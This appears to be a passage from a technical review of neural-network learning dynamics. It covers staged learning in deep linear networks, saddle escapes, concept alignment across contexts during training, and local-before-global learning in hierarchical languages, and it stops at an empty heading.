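Real data also contain noise, and a weak category can get lost in it. Suppose there are $N_o$ objects and $N_f$ features, and a category consists of $K_o$ of the objects and $K_f$ of the features. An object in the category has each of the category's features with probability $p$, while every other pairing occurs with a lower probability $q$. Saxe and colleagues found that learning depends on one combination of these numbers, which they call category coherence:

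$$C = \mathrm{SNR}\,\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}, \qquad \mathrm{SNR} = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

If $C$ is 1 or less, the network never learns the category, however long it trains on the same data, because the category's mode is indistinguishable from the modes that random noise produces. A network with enough hidden units can still memorise which object has which feature, but nothing in its hidden layer represents the category.

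Their example has 1,000 objects and 1,600 features. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 1, which would be the case if category members had each feature 40% of the time against a background rate of 10%. A category of 40 objects and 40 features then has a coherence of 1.26, while one of 35 and 35 has 0.97 and is lost. Saxe and colleagues write that the network can easily learn the larger one. That seems generous. With $c = N_o/N_f$ and $\theta^2 = \sqrt{c}\,C$, their formula for the squared cosine similarity between the learned pattern of features and the true one is

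$$1 - \frac{c+\theta^2}{\theta^2(\theta^2+1)}$$

which gives a cosine of only about 0.43 here. The network has picked up the category but mixed it with a lot of noise.

If the same kind of dataset has ten times as many objects and features, and the category is ten times as large in both, the coherence rises to 12.6 and the cosine to 0.95. The result applies to large datasets with categories that don't overlap, so it doesn't directly give a threshold for a concept in a language model.

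### Can the middle level come first?

People name things most readily at a middle level, such as "chair", and Saxe and colleagues asked whether a network could learn that level first, given the right pattern of similarities between items. In a regular tree, the squared singular value for a level is the sum of an item's similarities to all members of its own category, including itself, minus the sum of its similarities to all members of a neighbouring category at that level. Similarities can be negative if an absent property counts as −1.

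For example, eight items might fall into two broad categories, each containing two middle categories of two items. Every item has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.6 to the other item in its middle category and 0 to anything in the other broad category. If its similarity to the remaining two items in its own broad category is 0.3, the squared singular values are 2.2 for the broad split, 1.0 for the middle split and 0.4 for the split between individual items. If that similarity is −0.3 instead, the values for the broad and middle splits swap, so the network learns the middle split first.

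This shows that the order depends on the data, but it explains less convincingly why "chair" is special. According to the formula, a network learns the middle level before the broad one only if neighbouring middle categories are less alike than items from different broad categories. For example, a chair would have to resemble a car more than it resembles a table.

### Large initial weights

The derivation requires small initial weights, uncorrelated inputs, squared error and linear units. The size of the initial weights may be the easiest condition to overlook, because a network can give the same answers at the end of training regardless of that size.

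Suppose one layer starts out much heavier than the other, so that $d$ has a large value $D$ and $c$ is close to zero. The heavy layer hardly changes, and the strength of the mode follows

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = D^2(s-a)$$

Every mode now approaches its final value at the same rate, as in a one-layer network, so the network no longer learns broad distinctions first. Researchers call this lazy learning, in contrast to rich learning, in which the hidden representation changes substantially. Nam and colleagues stress that the balance of the weights between layers matters as well as their size. Networks with large but balanced weights can still show rich learning.

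Saxe and colleagues also compared the networks after training. Two networks that started from different small random weights ended up with nearly identical similarities between items in their hidden layers. Two that started from large random weights ended up with hidden similarities that differed from each other, which their outputs alone would not have revealed because both had learned the correct answers.

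The boundary between lazy learning and learning in stages is less simple in deep networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) distinguishes three regimes as the initial weights shrink: lazy learning, a complicated "mean-field" regime at the transition, and learning in stages.

### Plateaus and saddles

With very small initial weights, the total error in the worked example falls in steps. Half the summed squared error starts at 6, drops to 2.5 when the network learns the living-things mode, then to 1 and finally to 0. On each plateau before the last, learning nearly stops because the weights are close to a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but moving in some direction would still reduce the error. Zero weights are one such point, because each matrix's change is proportional to the other matrix. Researchers call this process saddle-to-saddle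 dynamics.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) extended the account beyond linear networks in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. A wide network contains the stationary points of narrower ones. If a narrow network has stopped learning, copying one of its hidden units and splitting the outgoing weight between the two copies gives a wider network that has the same output and has also stopped learning. The paper shows that units with equal weights receive equal gradients and stay equal, so a wide network can behave like a narrow one for a long time. Each escape from a saddle then increases the number of units that compute different things. Linear networks gain modes this way, ReLU networks gain bends in their output, and attention models gain attention heads.

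For linear networks, the strongest mode leads the first escape. If the initial weights have size $\varepsilon$, then by the time the weights along the strongest mode have reached a size of about 1, the rest have only reached a size of order

$$\varepsilon^{\,1-s_2/s_1}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two largest singular values. In the example with four living things the exponent is about 0.35, so making the initial weights a hundred times smaller makes the leftover only about five times smaller. Clean stages therefore require extremely small weights or large gaps between singular values.

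Zhang and colleagues found that in attention models without the usual softmax function, the stages come from chance differences in the heads' initial weights, rather than from gaps between singular values as in linear networks. A staircase in the loss therefore does not by itself show that the data contain a matching series of distinctions. They prove their results on stationary points and equal units for many kinds of network, but their argument that training follows this path is partly heuristic, and they work it out in detail only for two-layer networks.

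### Learning while the loss is flat

The assumption that the weights start out lined up with the modes leaves out an early part of training. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (Atanasov et al., 2021) calls this part silent alignment, because the network turns towards the useful directions before the loss has noticeably fallen. Alignment here means that the network's directions match those in the data, not that a concept has the same direction in several contexts.

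Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, calculated how a network learns when one layer starts at zero and the other starts with random weights whose size is set by a small number $\rho$. In units where $\tau = 1$, the directions begin to match the data within a time of about 1, however small $\rho$ is, while the output and the loss barely change. The strengths grow only on a time scale of $\ln(1/\rho)$. At time $k\ln(1/\rho)$, the network has learned the modes with singular values above $1/(2k)$ and almost nothing of the others. This agrees with the S-shaped curves above, which reach their halfway points at about $\ln(s/\varepsilon)/(2s)$.

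When the data have very many modes with closely spaced strengths, the separate steps merge into a continuous sweep from strong modes to weak ones. The loss curve can therefore be smooth even when the network learns the modes in a strict order. Martin and colleagues conclude that the loss alone is a poor indicator of when a network learns features.

This explanation assumes that inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. One-hot inputs in equal numbers meet this assumption automatically, but images and text do not. Atanasov and colleagues found that when inputs violate it, the directions have to keep changing while the loss is falling, so the silent phase cannot complete the alignment. A likely reason, based on the gradient equations, is that tiny weights grow along the modes of $\Sigma^{yx}$, but the final solution is $\Sigma^{yx}(\Sigma^x)^{-1}$, which generally has different modes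 when inputs are correlated. Martin and colleagues expect the early alignment to still occur, because the terms involving $\Sigma^x$ are negligible when the weights are tiny, but their proof doesn't cover inputs that violate the assumption.

Uneven inputs can also make a network learn some modes before others, even without depth. In the one-layer models that Nam and colleagues describe, the weight for each input approaches its target at a rate equal to that input's average squared value. These models therefore learn the weights for common or large inputs first, regardless of how strongly those inputs predict the output.

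### Deep and nonlinear networks

Several of the newer results hold for losses other than squared error, at least near the first saddle. While the output is close to zero, any smooth loss is approximately linear in the output, and its slope at zero determines which way the weights grow. Bantzis and colleagues used this to prove that in deep ReLU networks, a single direction dominates the weights of the later layers along the fastest way out of the first saddle. The ratio of layer $\ell$'s largest singular value to its second largest grows at least like $\ell^{1/4}$, which only doubles between layer 1 and layer 16. The first few layers can be more complicated, and on one simple dataset the first layer needed two directions from the start. It is still a conjecture that such networks then move through a series of further saddles.

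Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how long the first plateau lasts in networks with smooth nonlinear activation functions. Its length depends on $r$, the number of layers that start with small weights of size $\varepsilon$, and the total number of layers changes it only by a constant factor. With one such layer, the length doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. With two it grows like $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, and with three or more it grows like $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the plateau about 1.5 times as long with two small layers, 10 times as long with three and 100 times as long with four.

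Rawal and DeWeese's other result limits the broad-first account. They trained networks with a single output number on targets made of several features, and the features left the first saddle together, in proportions fixed by the data. This happens because with one output, $\Sigma^{yx}$ has one row and therefore only one singular value, so there are no separate modes to learn in order. Successive stages at this point require several outputs, such as the seven properties of the four living things. Rawal and DeWeese also assume that the target has some linear correlation with the inputs, which rules out targets that depend only on combinations of inputs.

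Nam and colleagues describe a test on targets of that kind, in which a two-layer ReLU network learned many parity tasks, some much more common than others. Each task was to determine whether an odd or even number of certain input bits were on. A linear model with the tasks built in, calibrated on the first task alone, accurately predicted when the network would learn the rest, from the most common to the rarest. Because the tasks were built in, the linear model explains the timing but not how the network discovered them. No task was more general than another, so the order reflected frequency rather than generality. In ordinary data, more general facts also tend to be more frequent, since every fact about a canary is also a fact about an animal, so it is hard to tell which of the two properties determines the order in which a network learns.

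## How a concept comes to lie along one direction during training

The theory of deep linear networks explains when a network learns a distinction, but not whether the distinction is aligned, meaning that it has the same direction in every context. Several proofs show that a concept should end up along a single direction, but they describe only the end of training. A theory published in July 2026 follows a concept's directions in different contexts throughout training, and predicts that they can line up early and later lose some of that alignment.

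### Theories of the finished network

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, formally defined a concept as a direction. They start from pairs of words that differ in only one respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". A language model has a vector for every word it might output, and it compares these vectors with its activity at the end of the text. Gender counts as linear if "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and all similar differences point the same way, whatever their lengths. They proved that this direction works as a linear probe for choosing between the words of a pair. Shifting the activity along a matching direction steers gender without changing concepts that can vary independently of it. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in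 Large Language Models*, extended the definition to features with no natural opposite, such as "is an animal".

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, found that next-token prediction gives one reason why a concept comes to lie along one direction. If the text makes it certain that the ruler is a woman, the probability of "king" relative to "queen" should be zero. The model computes probabilities with exponentials, so this ratio can approach zero only if the difference between the two word vectors keeps growing. In their simplified problem, every update to the difference between a male word and its female counterpart is a combination of the same two text vectors, one for "male" and one for "female". The random part that each difference started with stays the same size while the shared part grows, so the cosine between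 any two differences tends to 1 as training time goes to infinity.

That proof keeps the text vectors fixed. A second proof allows them to be trained too, if all the vectors start at right angles to each other and with equal lengths. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosines between differences of word vectors rose quickly as the loss fell, and ended between 0.97 and 0.997. In LLaMA-2, a real language model, the alignment was only partial. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of language and to the possibility that some concepts need more than one dimension.

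Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, reached a similar conclusion for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their example is handwritten digits labeled as odd or even and as small or large. If the network represents the four groups at the corners of a rectangle, the odd–even direction is the same for small and large digits, and the abstraction score (called the parallelism score in neuroscience) is 1. The score is 0 if the groups are at the corners of a tetrahedron, even though a linear probe can read both properties just as well. The paper proves that when the network trains on exactly these labels, with a small penalty on large weights, the score is 1 at every global minimum of the loss. The proof does not cover how training reaches such a minimum.

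Park, Choe and Veitch pointed out that one can stretch and shear all the word vectors and apply the opposite change to the text vectors without altering any prediction. Parallel vectors stay parallel under such a change, but a cosine of 0.67 can become any other value between −1 and 1. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the general point that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. The predictions alone therefore can't explain a score below 1, and an explanation has to include how the network trained.

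### Shape, colour and their interaction

The 2026 theory uses the smallest case in which the question makes sense, with two shapes and two colours. Let $\mu$ be the average hidden activity for one kind of item. The shape directions in the two colours, and the abstraction score $\alpha$, are

$$u_{\text{red}} = \mu_{\text{red square}} - \mu_{\text{red circle}} \qquad u_{\text{blue}} = \mu_{\text{blue square}} - \mu_{\text{blue circle}} \qquad \alpha = \cos(u_{\text{red}}, u_{\text{blue}})$$

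Any four averages split into a part common to all items, a part for shape, a part for colour and a part for the combination of the two. The shape part, called the signal mode, moves every square away from every circle by the same amount. The combination part, called the interaction mode, moves red squares and blue circles one way and the other two kinds the opposite way. It therefore adds to the shape direction in red and subtracts from it in blue. If the two modes are at right angles, as the theory assumes, the score depends only on $\nu$, the squared size of the interaction divided by that of the signal:

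$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}$$

The score is 1 with no interaction, 0 when the modes are equal, and negative when the interaction is stronger. A negative score means that the direction for "square" in red points towards "circle" in blue.

The score also determines how well a probe carries over to a new context. Suppose someone trains a probe on red items by taking the difference of the averages, then uses it on blue ones. If the probe's scores have a bell-shaped spread $\sigma$ within each shape, the error rate is approximately

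$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert\,\alpha}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the blue shapes are four standard deviations apart, a score of 1 gives 2% errors, 0.67 gives 9% and 0 gives 50%. The formula is a little optimistic, because it moves the probe's threshold to the midpoint of the blue items, which someone using a probe in a new context may not know.

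### The final score

In a linear network with one hidden layer, each mode grows separately, much as in the deep linear networks of Saxe and colleagues. Let $\lambda_m$ be the squared strength of mode $m$ in the hidden layer, and let $x_m$ and $y_m$ be its squared strengths in the inputs and in the targets. Then

$$\frac{d\lambda_m}{dt} = 2\gamma\,x_m y_m\,\frac{\lambda_m}{(1+\gamma\lambda_m)^2}$$

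where a larger $\gamma$ means a weaker penalty on the output weights. While $\lambda_m$ is small, the mode grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $x_m y_m$. Once it is large, the output layer already predicts that part of the target well, so there is little error left to drive it, and $\lambda_m$ grows only like $\sqrt{x_m y_m t}$.

The ratio of the two modes therefore settles at a square root. If $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ are the interaction-to-signal ratios in the inputs and targets, the final score is

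$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

For $\nu_x = \nu_y = 0.2$, the square root is 0.2 and the final score is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. If either ratio is zero, the final score is 1. This agrees with the result on digits, where the targets were exactly the two labels and had no interaction. But targets often have some interaction. For example, a network might have to predict a property that only red squares and blue circles share. In next-token prediction, each target is a single word drawn at random from many possible ones, and this randomness can also add some interaction.

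### Why the score overshoots

With both ratios at 0.2, the interaction at first grows at only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the signal's rate, so the score climbs towards 1. The signal then slows down because the network has learned most of what the signal can predict. The interaction is still growing exponentially and catches up, so the score falls back to 0.67. Similarly, the split between animals and plants among the four living things was most pronounced partway through training.

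The size of the initial weights determines how far the score overshoots. The table applies the growth equation to this example. A wide network with random weights starts with nearly the same ratio as its inputs, so the score both starts and ends at 0.67. The first column gives the signal's starting strength as $\gamma\lambda$, and one unit of time is how long the signal initially takes to grow by a factor of $e$.

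| Starting strength | Highest score | Time spent above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | none |
| 1 | 0.87 | none |
| 0.01 | 0.998 | about 150 |
| 0.000001 | above 0.999 | about 410 |

Small initial weights keep the score high for a long time because both modes have to grow from almost nothing. When the signal is strong enough for its growth to slow, the interaction is still tiny and has to grow exponentially for a long time before it noticeably affects the score. The time the score spends near 1 increases with the logarithm of one over the starting strength, so smaller initial weights can extend it without limit.

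In the third row, the score passes 0.95 after about 2 units of time and peaks after about 22. It then declines slowly, dropping below 0.95 after about 153 units and reaching 0.74 after 1,000 and 0.69 after 10,000. Someone who stopped this run at 100 units would find an almost perfectly aligned concept and have no reason to suspect that the alignment was temporary. The proof by Jiang and colleagues doesn't rule out temporary alignment in other training problems, because it shows a limit of 1 only for a loss that contains no interaction.

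The equation assumes that the output layer always has the best weights for the current hidden layer, but real networks train both layers at once. When the two procedures were compared in a small network over 12 random starts, the score followed different paths early on, with the peak appearing under the simplified procedure. The scores became close only later. The final value therefore seems more reliable than the exact shape of the early rise.

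### Depth

Deeper layers score higher if the targets have less interaction than the inputs. In a deep linear network whose layers are balanced, every layer amplifies the signal relative to the interaction by the same factor. Suppose $\nu_x = 0.5$ and $\nu_y = 0.05$, and the network has three hidden layers. At the end of training, each step towards the output multiplies the ratio by 0.56:

| | Inputs | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Targets |
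|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio $\nu$ | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Score $\alpha$ | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

Adding layers also brings the last layer closer to the targets. Its final score would be 0.73 with one hidden layer and 0.88 with eight. If the targets had more interaction than the inputs, adding layers would lower the score.

### What nonlinear units change

In a nonlinear network, one can measure the score before or after each unit applies its function to its weighted sum of inputs. For very wide layers in which these sums follow a normal distribution, the theory proves that the score after is the score before multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. The proof of this attenuation law covers the error function, which is S-shaped, and the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them. Applying either function never improves a positive score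 and usually makes it worse.

The function can lower the score substantially. Suppose the score before the function is exactly 1, shape and colour are equally strong, and the activity is centred on zero. The theory's formula for an ordinary ReLU then gives a score of $1/(\pi-1)$, or about 0.47. Colour affects which ReLU units have negative sums and so output zero, which means a change of shape shows up in partly different units for red and blue items. The error function treats positive and negative sums symmetrically, and in this example it leaves the score at 1.

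The score of 0.47 is lower than the score of 1 that ReLU activity reached in the digit result, probably because the units can do different things in the two cases. At a global minimum, they can have whatever pattern of responses gives the lowest loss, including patterns in which particular units specialise. The wide-layer theory instead treats every unit as a random draw from the same normal distribution, so units can't specialise. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the attenuation law holds for a real network that has trained for a long time, and this needs to be tested.

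The final score also depends on the activation function. With error-function units it stays close to the linear formula, but with ReLU units it depends much more on the inputs and much less on the targets. When the targets have no interaction, a linear network reaches a pre-activation score of 1 whatever its inputs are, but under some further symmetry assumptions a pure ReLU network does so only if $\nu_x$ is at most 1. As the interaction in the inputs grows far beyond the signal, the ReLU network's score falls towards −1, so the shape direction reverses between colours even though the targets don't require this. The researchers conjecture, but did not test, that this dependence on inputs may be why ReLU-like functions do well at next-token prediction, where the inputs have a lot of structure and nobody can clean up the targets.

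### Tests in larger networks

The closest test of the path itself trained small ResNets, image networks whose layers add to a running total, on simple computer-generated scenes from the 3dshapes dataset. The scenes showed red and blue cubes and spheres, with varying floor colour, wall colour, size and orientation. Over 20 random starts for each setting, the highest score during training fell as the initial weights got larger. In separate runs with 2 to 8 residual blocks, also with 20 starts each, the final score rose with depth, and within the 8-block networks it rose from block to block. These networks break most of the theory's assumptions, so the agreement is encouraging, but it covers only the direction of each effect, not the values. The first result also uses each run's peak score, which doesn't by itself show how far the score fell afterwards.

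To test the attenuation law in large models, the researchers used DINOv3, a vision model with 24 layers. In each layer, they temporarily replaced the nonlinear function in the feed-forward part with one that leaves its input unchanged, then measured the shape score again on the same 3dshapes images. The score rose or stayed the same in every layer. Without any replacement, it also increased through the layers, as the depth result predicts.

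They did the same in the last layer of Gemma 4 E2B, one of Google's open language models, for 18 bilingual concepts such as English versus Spanish. Each concept had 80 word pairs, such as "water" and "agua", and the score was the average cosine between the differences for every two pairs. It rose for all 18 concepts, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average. A probe trained on half the pairs and tested on the rest improved or held steady for 17 of them, and average accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.3%.

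Each test had only 80 words, so that gain of about one percentage point is less than one word per concept. The single decline, for French versus Spanish, was one word. The consistent rise in the score is better evidence for the law than the probe results.

A probe can be 94% accurate even though the score is only 0.207. The score compares individual word pairs, and "water" and "agua" differ in many ways unrelated to Spanish. A probe averages those differences out. If they are independent from pair to pair, the averages over two separate sets of 40 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.91. So a score from single pairs can't be compared with one from group averages, like those for squares and circles.

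*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) gives another reason for caution about treating a concept as a single direction in fully trained language models. For each concept, it reports a search in eight neutral contexts for the direction that most promotes the concept at a given place in the text. In early layers, the directions for the same concept were almost at right angles across contexts. They became more alike in later layers, but in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2, and a direction moved to another context kept only 10–40% of its alignment with the concept. The increase in similarity through the layers matches the depth result, although the direction that most promotes a concept is not the same as a difference between averages.

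The Gemma test used a finished model, so it can't show whether the score in a language model rises, overshoots and falls back during training. The closest evidence from training checkpoints comes from a different measure, Concept Energy, which Wang and colleagues tracked in the Pythia models. In the one-billion-parameter model, it was close to zero for most tasks during the first 32 steps. For classification tasks it mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000, and for six of them, including parts of speech and named entities, it then declined but stayed positive. The rise and fall look like an overshoot, but Concept Energy doesn't compare a concept's directions in two contexts, as the score does, so the score could have followed a different path.

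## Theories in which local patterns are learned before global ones

Deep linear networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones. In another group of theories, a network first learns which words go together in a phrase, then how phrases make up a sentence, and only much later what makes a whole page coherent. The two orders seem opposed but are compatible, because the theories describe different kinds of hierarchy. However, they make opposite predictions about when a network learns a concept such as deception.

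### A language of interchangeable parts

Much of this work uses the random hierarchy model, an artificial language introduced by Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. Each text starts as a single symbol, which is its class. A production rule replaces that symbol with a short string of lower-level symbols, more rules replace each of those, and the network receives the string produced after $L$ rounds. Every symbol has $m$ equally likely expansions, and no two symbols share an expansion.

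For example, the class "request" might expand into an opening and an appeal. The opening becomes "could you" or "would you", and the appeal becomes "pass me" or "hand me". The two openings are synonyms because swapping them changes the words but not the higher-level classes. In the actual model the rules are random, so synonyms need not look alike, and the network has to learn which strings are synonyms.

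The number of possible texts grows absurdly fast. With ten classes, ten expansions per symbol and two symbols in each expansion, there are $10^8$ texts for $L=3$ and $10^{16}$ for $L=4$. In the experiments, two-layer networks needed a sizeable share of all possible texts. Deep convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position, needed only about

$$P^* \approx n_c\,m^L$$

training examples, where $n_c$ is the number of classes. That is 10,000 for $L=3$ and 100,000 for $L=4$, so with $m=10$ each added level makes the task ten times as expensive.

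### Finding synonyms by counting

The formula comes from comparing signal with noise. Because the choice between "could you" and "would you" is independent of everything else in the text, the two occur equally often within each class, including requests. A network can therefore group strings by their pattern of frequencies across classes, without having learned any of the rules.

To do that, it needs the frequencies of different groups to differ noticeably. A given class can reach a given position through $m^L$ sequences of choices, which end in one of $mv$ possible strings, where $v$ is the number of symbols at each level. More levels mean more random choices, which average out the differences between classes. Against this signal stands the sampling noise from having only $P$ examples:

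$$\text{signal} \approx \sqrt{\frac{mv}{m^L}} \qquad \text{noise} \approx \sqrt{\frac{n_c\,mv}{P}}$$

The two are equal when $P = n_c m^L$, which is also the amount of training data at which deep networks started to succeed. Cagnetta and colleagues proved for a simplified network that one step of gradient descent on that much data is enough to group the lowest-level synonyms. When they changed the rules so that every string was equally common in every class, deep networks mostly performed close to chance, even after training on more than 90% of all possible texts.

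This classification task doesn't give a local-first order, however. As the researchers increased the amount of data, the networks stopped reacting to swapped synonyms at all levels together. The lowest level is furthest from the class label and therefore needs the most data, so a dataset large enough for it is large enough for the rest. (This is a result about the size of the dataset. Within a single training run, the lower levels could still form first.)

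Ren, Dandi and colleagues (January 2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that, under mild conditions on the rules, a deep convolutional network with $L$ layers can learn the language from about $m^L$ examples. The exponent has a correction that becomes negligible in large problems. The idea behind the proof is that the label must correlate with the lower-level parts, each layer must get a signal clean enough to avoid overfitting, and the next layer must be able to reuse what that layer learns.

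The proof assumes that the layers are trained one at a time, from the input upwards, and that the designer knows how many symbols each rule produces. So it shows that bottom-up learning works, but not that ordinary training, which changes all the layers at once, proceeds that way. It also doesn't prove the other half of the conjecture, that shallow networks need vastly more data.

### Why token prediction brings the levels in one by one

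Language models predict tokens instead of class labels, which changes the order in which levels are learned. The target is at the bottom of the tree, next to the lowest-level strings, and its longest path is to the highest levels. For each choice between synonyms along the path that the network hasn't yet learned to ignore, it needs $m$ times as much data.

Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, compare this with a third task, in which the network predicts its own representation of a hidden part of the text. Their formulas give the following amounts of data for a language with $L=4$, $m=10$ and 20 symbols at each level, including 20 classes. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the amounts are useful mainly for their ratios.

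| Synonyms the network groups | Classifying texts | Predicting tokens | Predicting its own representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (lowest) | 200,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Level 2 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Level 3 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |

Only the middle column shows local patterns being learned from less data than global ones. In the last column, the target becomes more abstract as the network's representations do, so the distance between them doesn't grow. Korchinski and colleagues proved this for a clustering algorithm and found the same scaling in data2vec, a system that learns from its own representations. Even there, the network can't learn a level until it has learned the one below, so the levels should still form in order during training.

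Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, found that convolutional networks improve faster than transformers on this language because reusing the same weights at every position gives them access to stronger correlations. An estimate of when one kind of network learns a pattern therefore doesn't apply to another.

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, proposed a version for real text. Tokens far apart are usually only weakly correlated, and a small dataset can't distinguish a weak correlation from chance. So a model trained on little text behaves as if it had a short context window, however long its real one is. In Shakespeare's plays, read character by character, they estimated that the usable window $t^*$ grows with the amount of text $P$ as

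$$t^* \sim P^{1/2.8}$$

Doubling the window therefore takes about seven times as much text. In a test of this prediction, transformers trained with windows of various lengths each stopped benefiting from more data at some point. Models with longer windows reached that point later, and the same exponent described how the amount of data needed to reach it grew with window length. Experiments on Wikipedia articles gave a similar result. This is decent evidence for the link between data and context, though it comes from small models and small collections of text. There is no proof that gradient descent has to follow the correlations in this way.

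### What half-trained generators produce

The staged order is easiest to see in diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained such models on the random hierarchy language, generated 1,024 texts from each, and counted how many obeyed the rules at each level. Models trained on an intermediate amount of data produced texts that followed the low-level rules but broke the high-level ones. The same stages appeared when the models received fresh examples at every step.

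They then trained a diffusion model with 165 million parameters on web text. Up to about 70 million tokens, its output was no more coherent than randomly drawn words. After a billion tokens, it produced short stretches that were roughly coherent, such as "But this way you became organic". After ten billion, one sample changed topic from a winter walk to a match against Juventus. Correlations between tokens in the output also extended over longer distances as training went on.

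Favero and colleagues compared generated images with real ones using the layers of a separate, already trained image network. The generated images matched real ones first in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, and later in the deeper layers.

These results show what the models express but don't settle how they represent it. For the artificial language, the researchers also checked the models' internal activity, which became insensitive to synonyms at higher and higher levels as the data increased. For web text, they had no known rules to check against. Any model that learns strong correlations before weak ones would come to show longer-range correlations in that text, whether or not it builds internal representations of phrases and sentences.

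### Simple statistics first

A related idea is that networks learn simple patterns before complex ones. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reported that training by stochastic gradient descent starts with an essentially linear classifier and moves on to more complex ones, but left open why. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) focused on the statistics of the data. They conjectured that a classifier first uses the average of each class, then the covariances (which pixels tend to be bright together, for instance), and then patterns that involve three or more inputs at once.

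They could derive this for a single artificial neuron. An approximate expansion of its learning equation gives, in turn,

$$w \propto \Delta\mu \qquad\text{then}\qquad w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is again the difference between the two class averages and $\Sigma_W$ the variation within classes. A correction from higher-order statistics follows. Curiously, these are the two ends of the family of directions that researchers compared for steering and probing: the neuron starts with the plain difference and moves towards the better classifier.

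For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. Refinetti and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained copies with the same starting weights on imitations of that dataset. One imitation reproduced only the averages and covariances of each class. For about 50 steps, the copy trained on it did as well on real photographs as the original network, so any further structure in the real photographs gave the network no measurable advantage during that time. Copies trained on two more realistic imitations kept up for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

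In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained networks on real images and tested them on altered ones. They changed images of one class to have the averages and covariances of another. Partway through training, a network assigned over 40% of these images to the class the statistics came from, compared with 10% expected by chance. Later in training, it mostly stopped classifying them this way.

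They also proved that for text, the equivalent statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs of tokens and so on. To test whether the Pythia language models learn these in order, they generated one set of nonsense text that matched real text only in its single-token frequencies, and another that matched its frequencies of adjacent pairs. The models' loss reached its early low first on the single-token text, then on the pair text, both between about steps 64 and 256. The loss then rose until about step 1,000, and in larger models it fell again as they learned to pick up the statistics of whatever text they were given. Biderman and colleagues cite a later study by Michaelov and others in which language models' predictions resembled single-token frequencies, then pairs, then triples, across model sizes and architectures.

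Belrose and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to explain why networks might learn simpler statistics before complex ones. The expansion expresses the average loss as a sum of terms for increasingly complex statistics. The $n$th-order term is divided by $n!$, so the terms for complex statistics contribute little at the start of training. This makes the order plausible, but it doesn't prove that the terms become important one after another as the weights change.

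A statistic can also be simple, in the sense of involving few tokens, without being local. How often "letter" and "burned" occur 500 tokens apart involves only two tokens, just like how often they occur side by side. The Pythia experiments left out pairs of tokens with gaps between them, so they can't show whether distance alone delays learning.

### Kinds and parts

A "higher" level can be more general or larger. In a taxonomy such as robin, bird and animal, higher levels are more general, and almost everything a network learns about robins also contributes to its concept of animals. In text, higher levels are larger, as letters make up words, words make up phrases, and phrases make up a passage on some topic. Learning one more phrase doesn't automatically teach the network anything about the passage.

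Each theory leaves out the hierarchy that the other describes. In the deep linear network, every item has its own input unit, so the network never has to combine smaller parts to identify a canary. In the random hierarchy model, the rules are random, so the symbols at one level don't fall into broader and narrower families. Neither theory predicts the order in which the other's hierarchy is learned, so both can be right about the same language model.

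The part-whole theory predicts little delay for concepts that a single word expresses. "Robin" is only a token or two, and a model can learn from nearby words that robins fly and oaks don't. It could therefore learn to tell animals from plants before it can tell robins from sparrows, and learn both distinctions long before it can follow an argument across a page.

The topic of a passage is a global property, but a single word such as "goalkeeper" often reveals it. In the random hierarchy model, by contrast, a high-level symbol is only weakly correlated with any single token, because many random choices lie between them. The delay the theory predicts in learning global patterns should therefore apply mainly to those that depend on how the parts of a text fit together.

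### Does the strongest correlation always come first?

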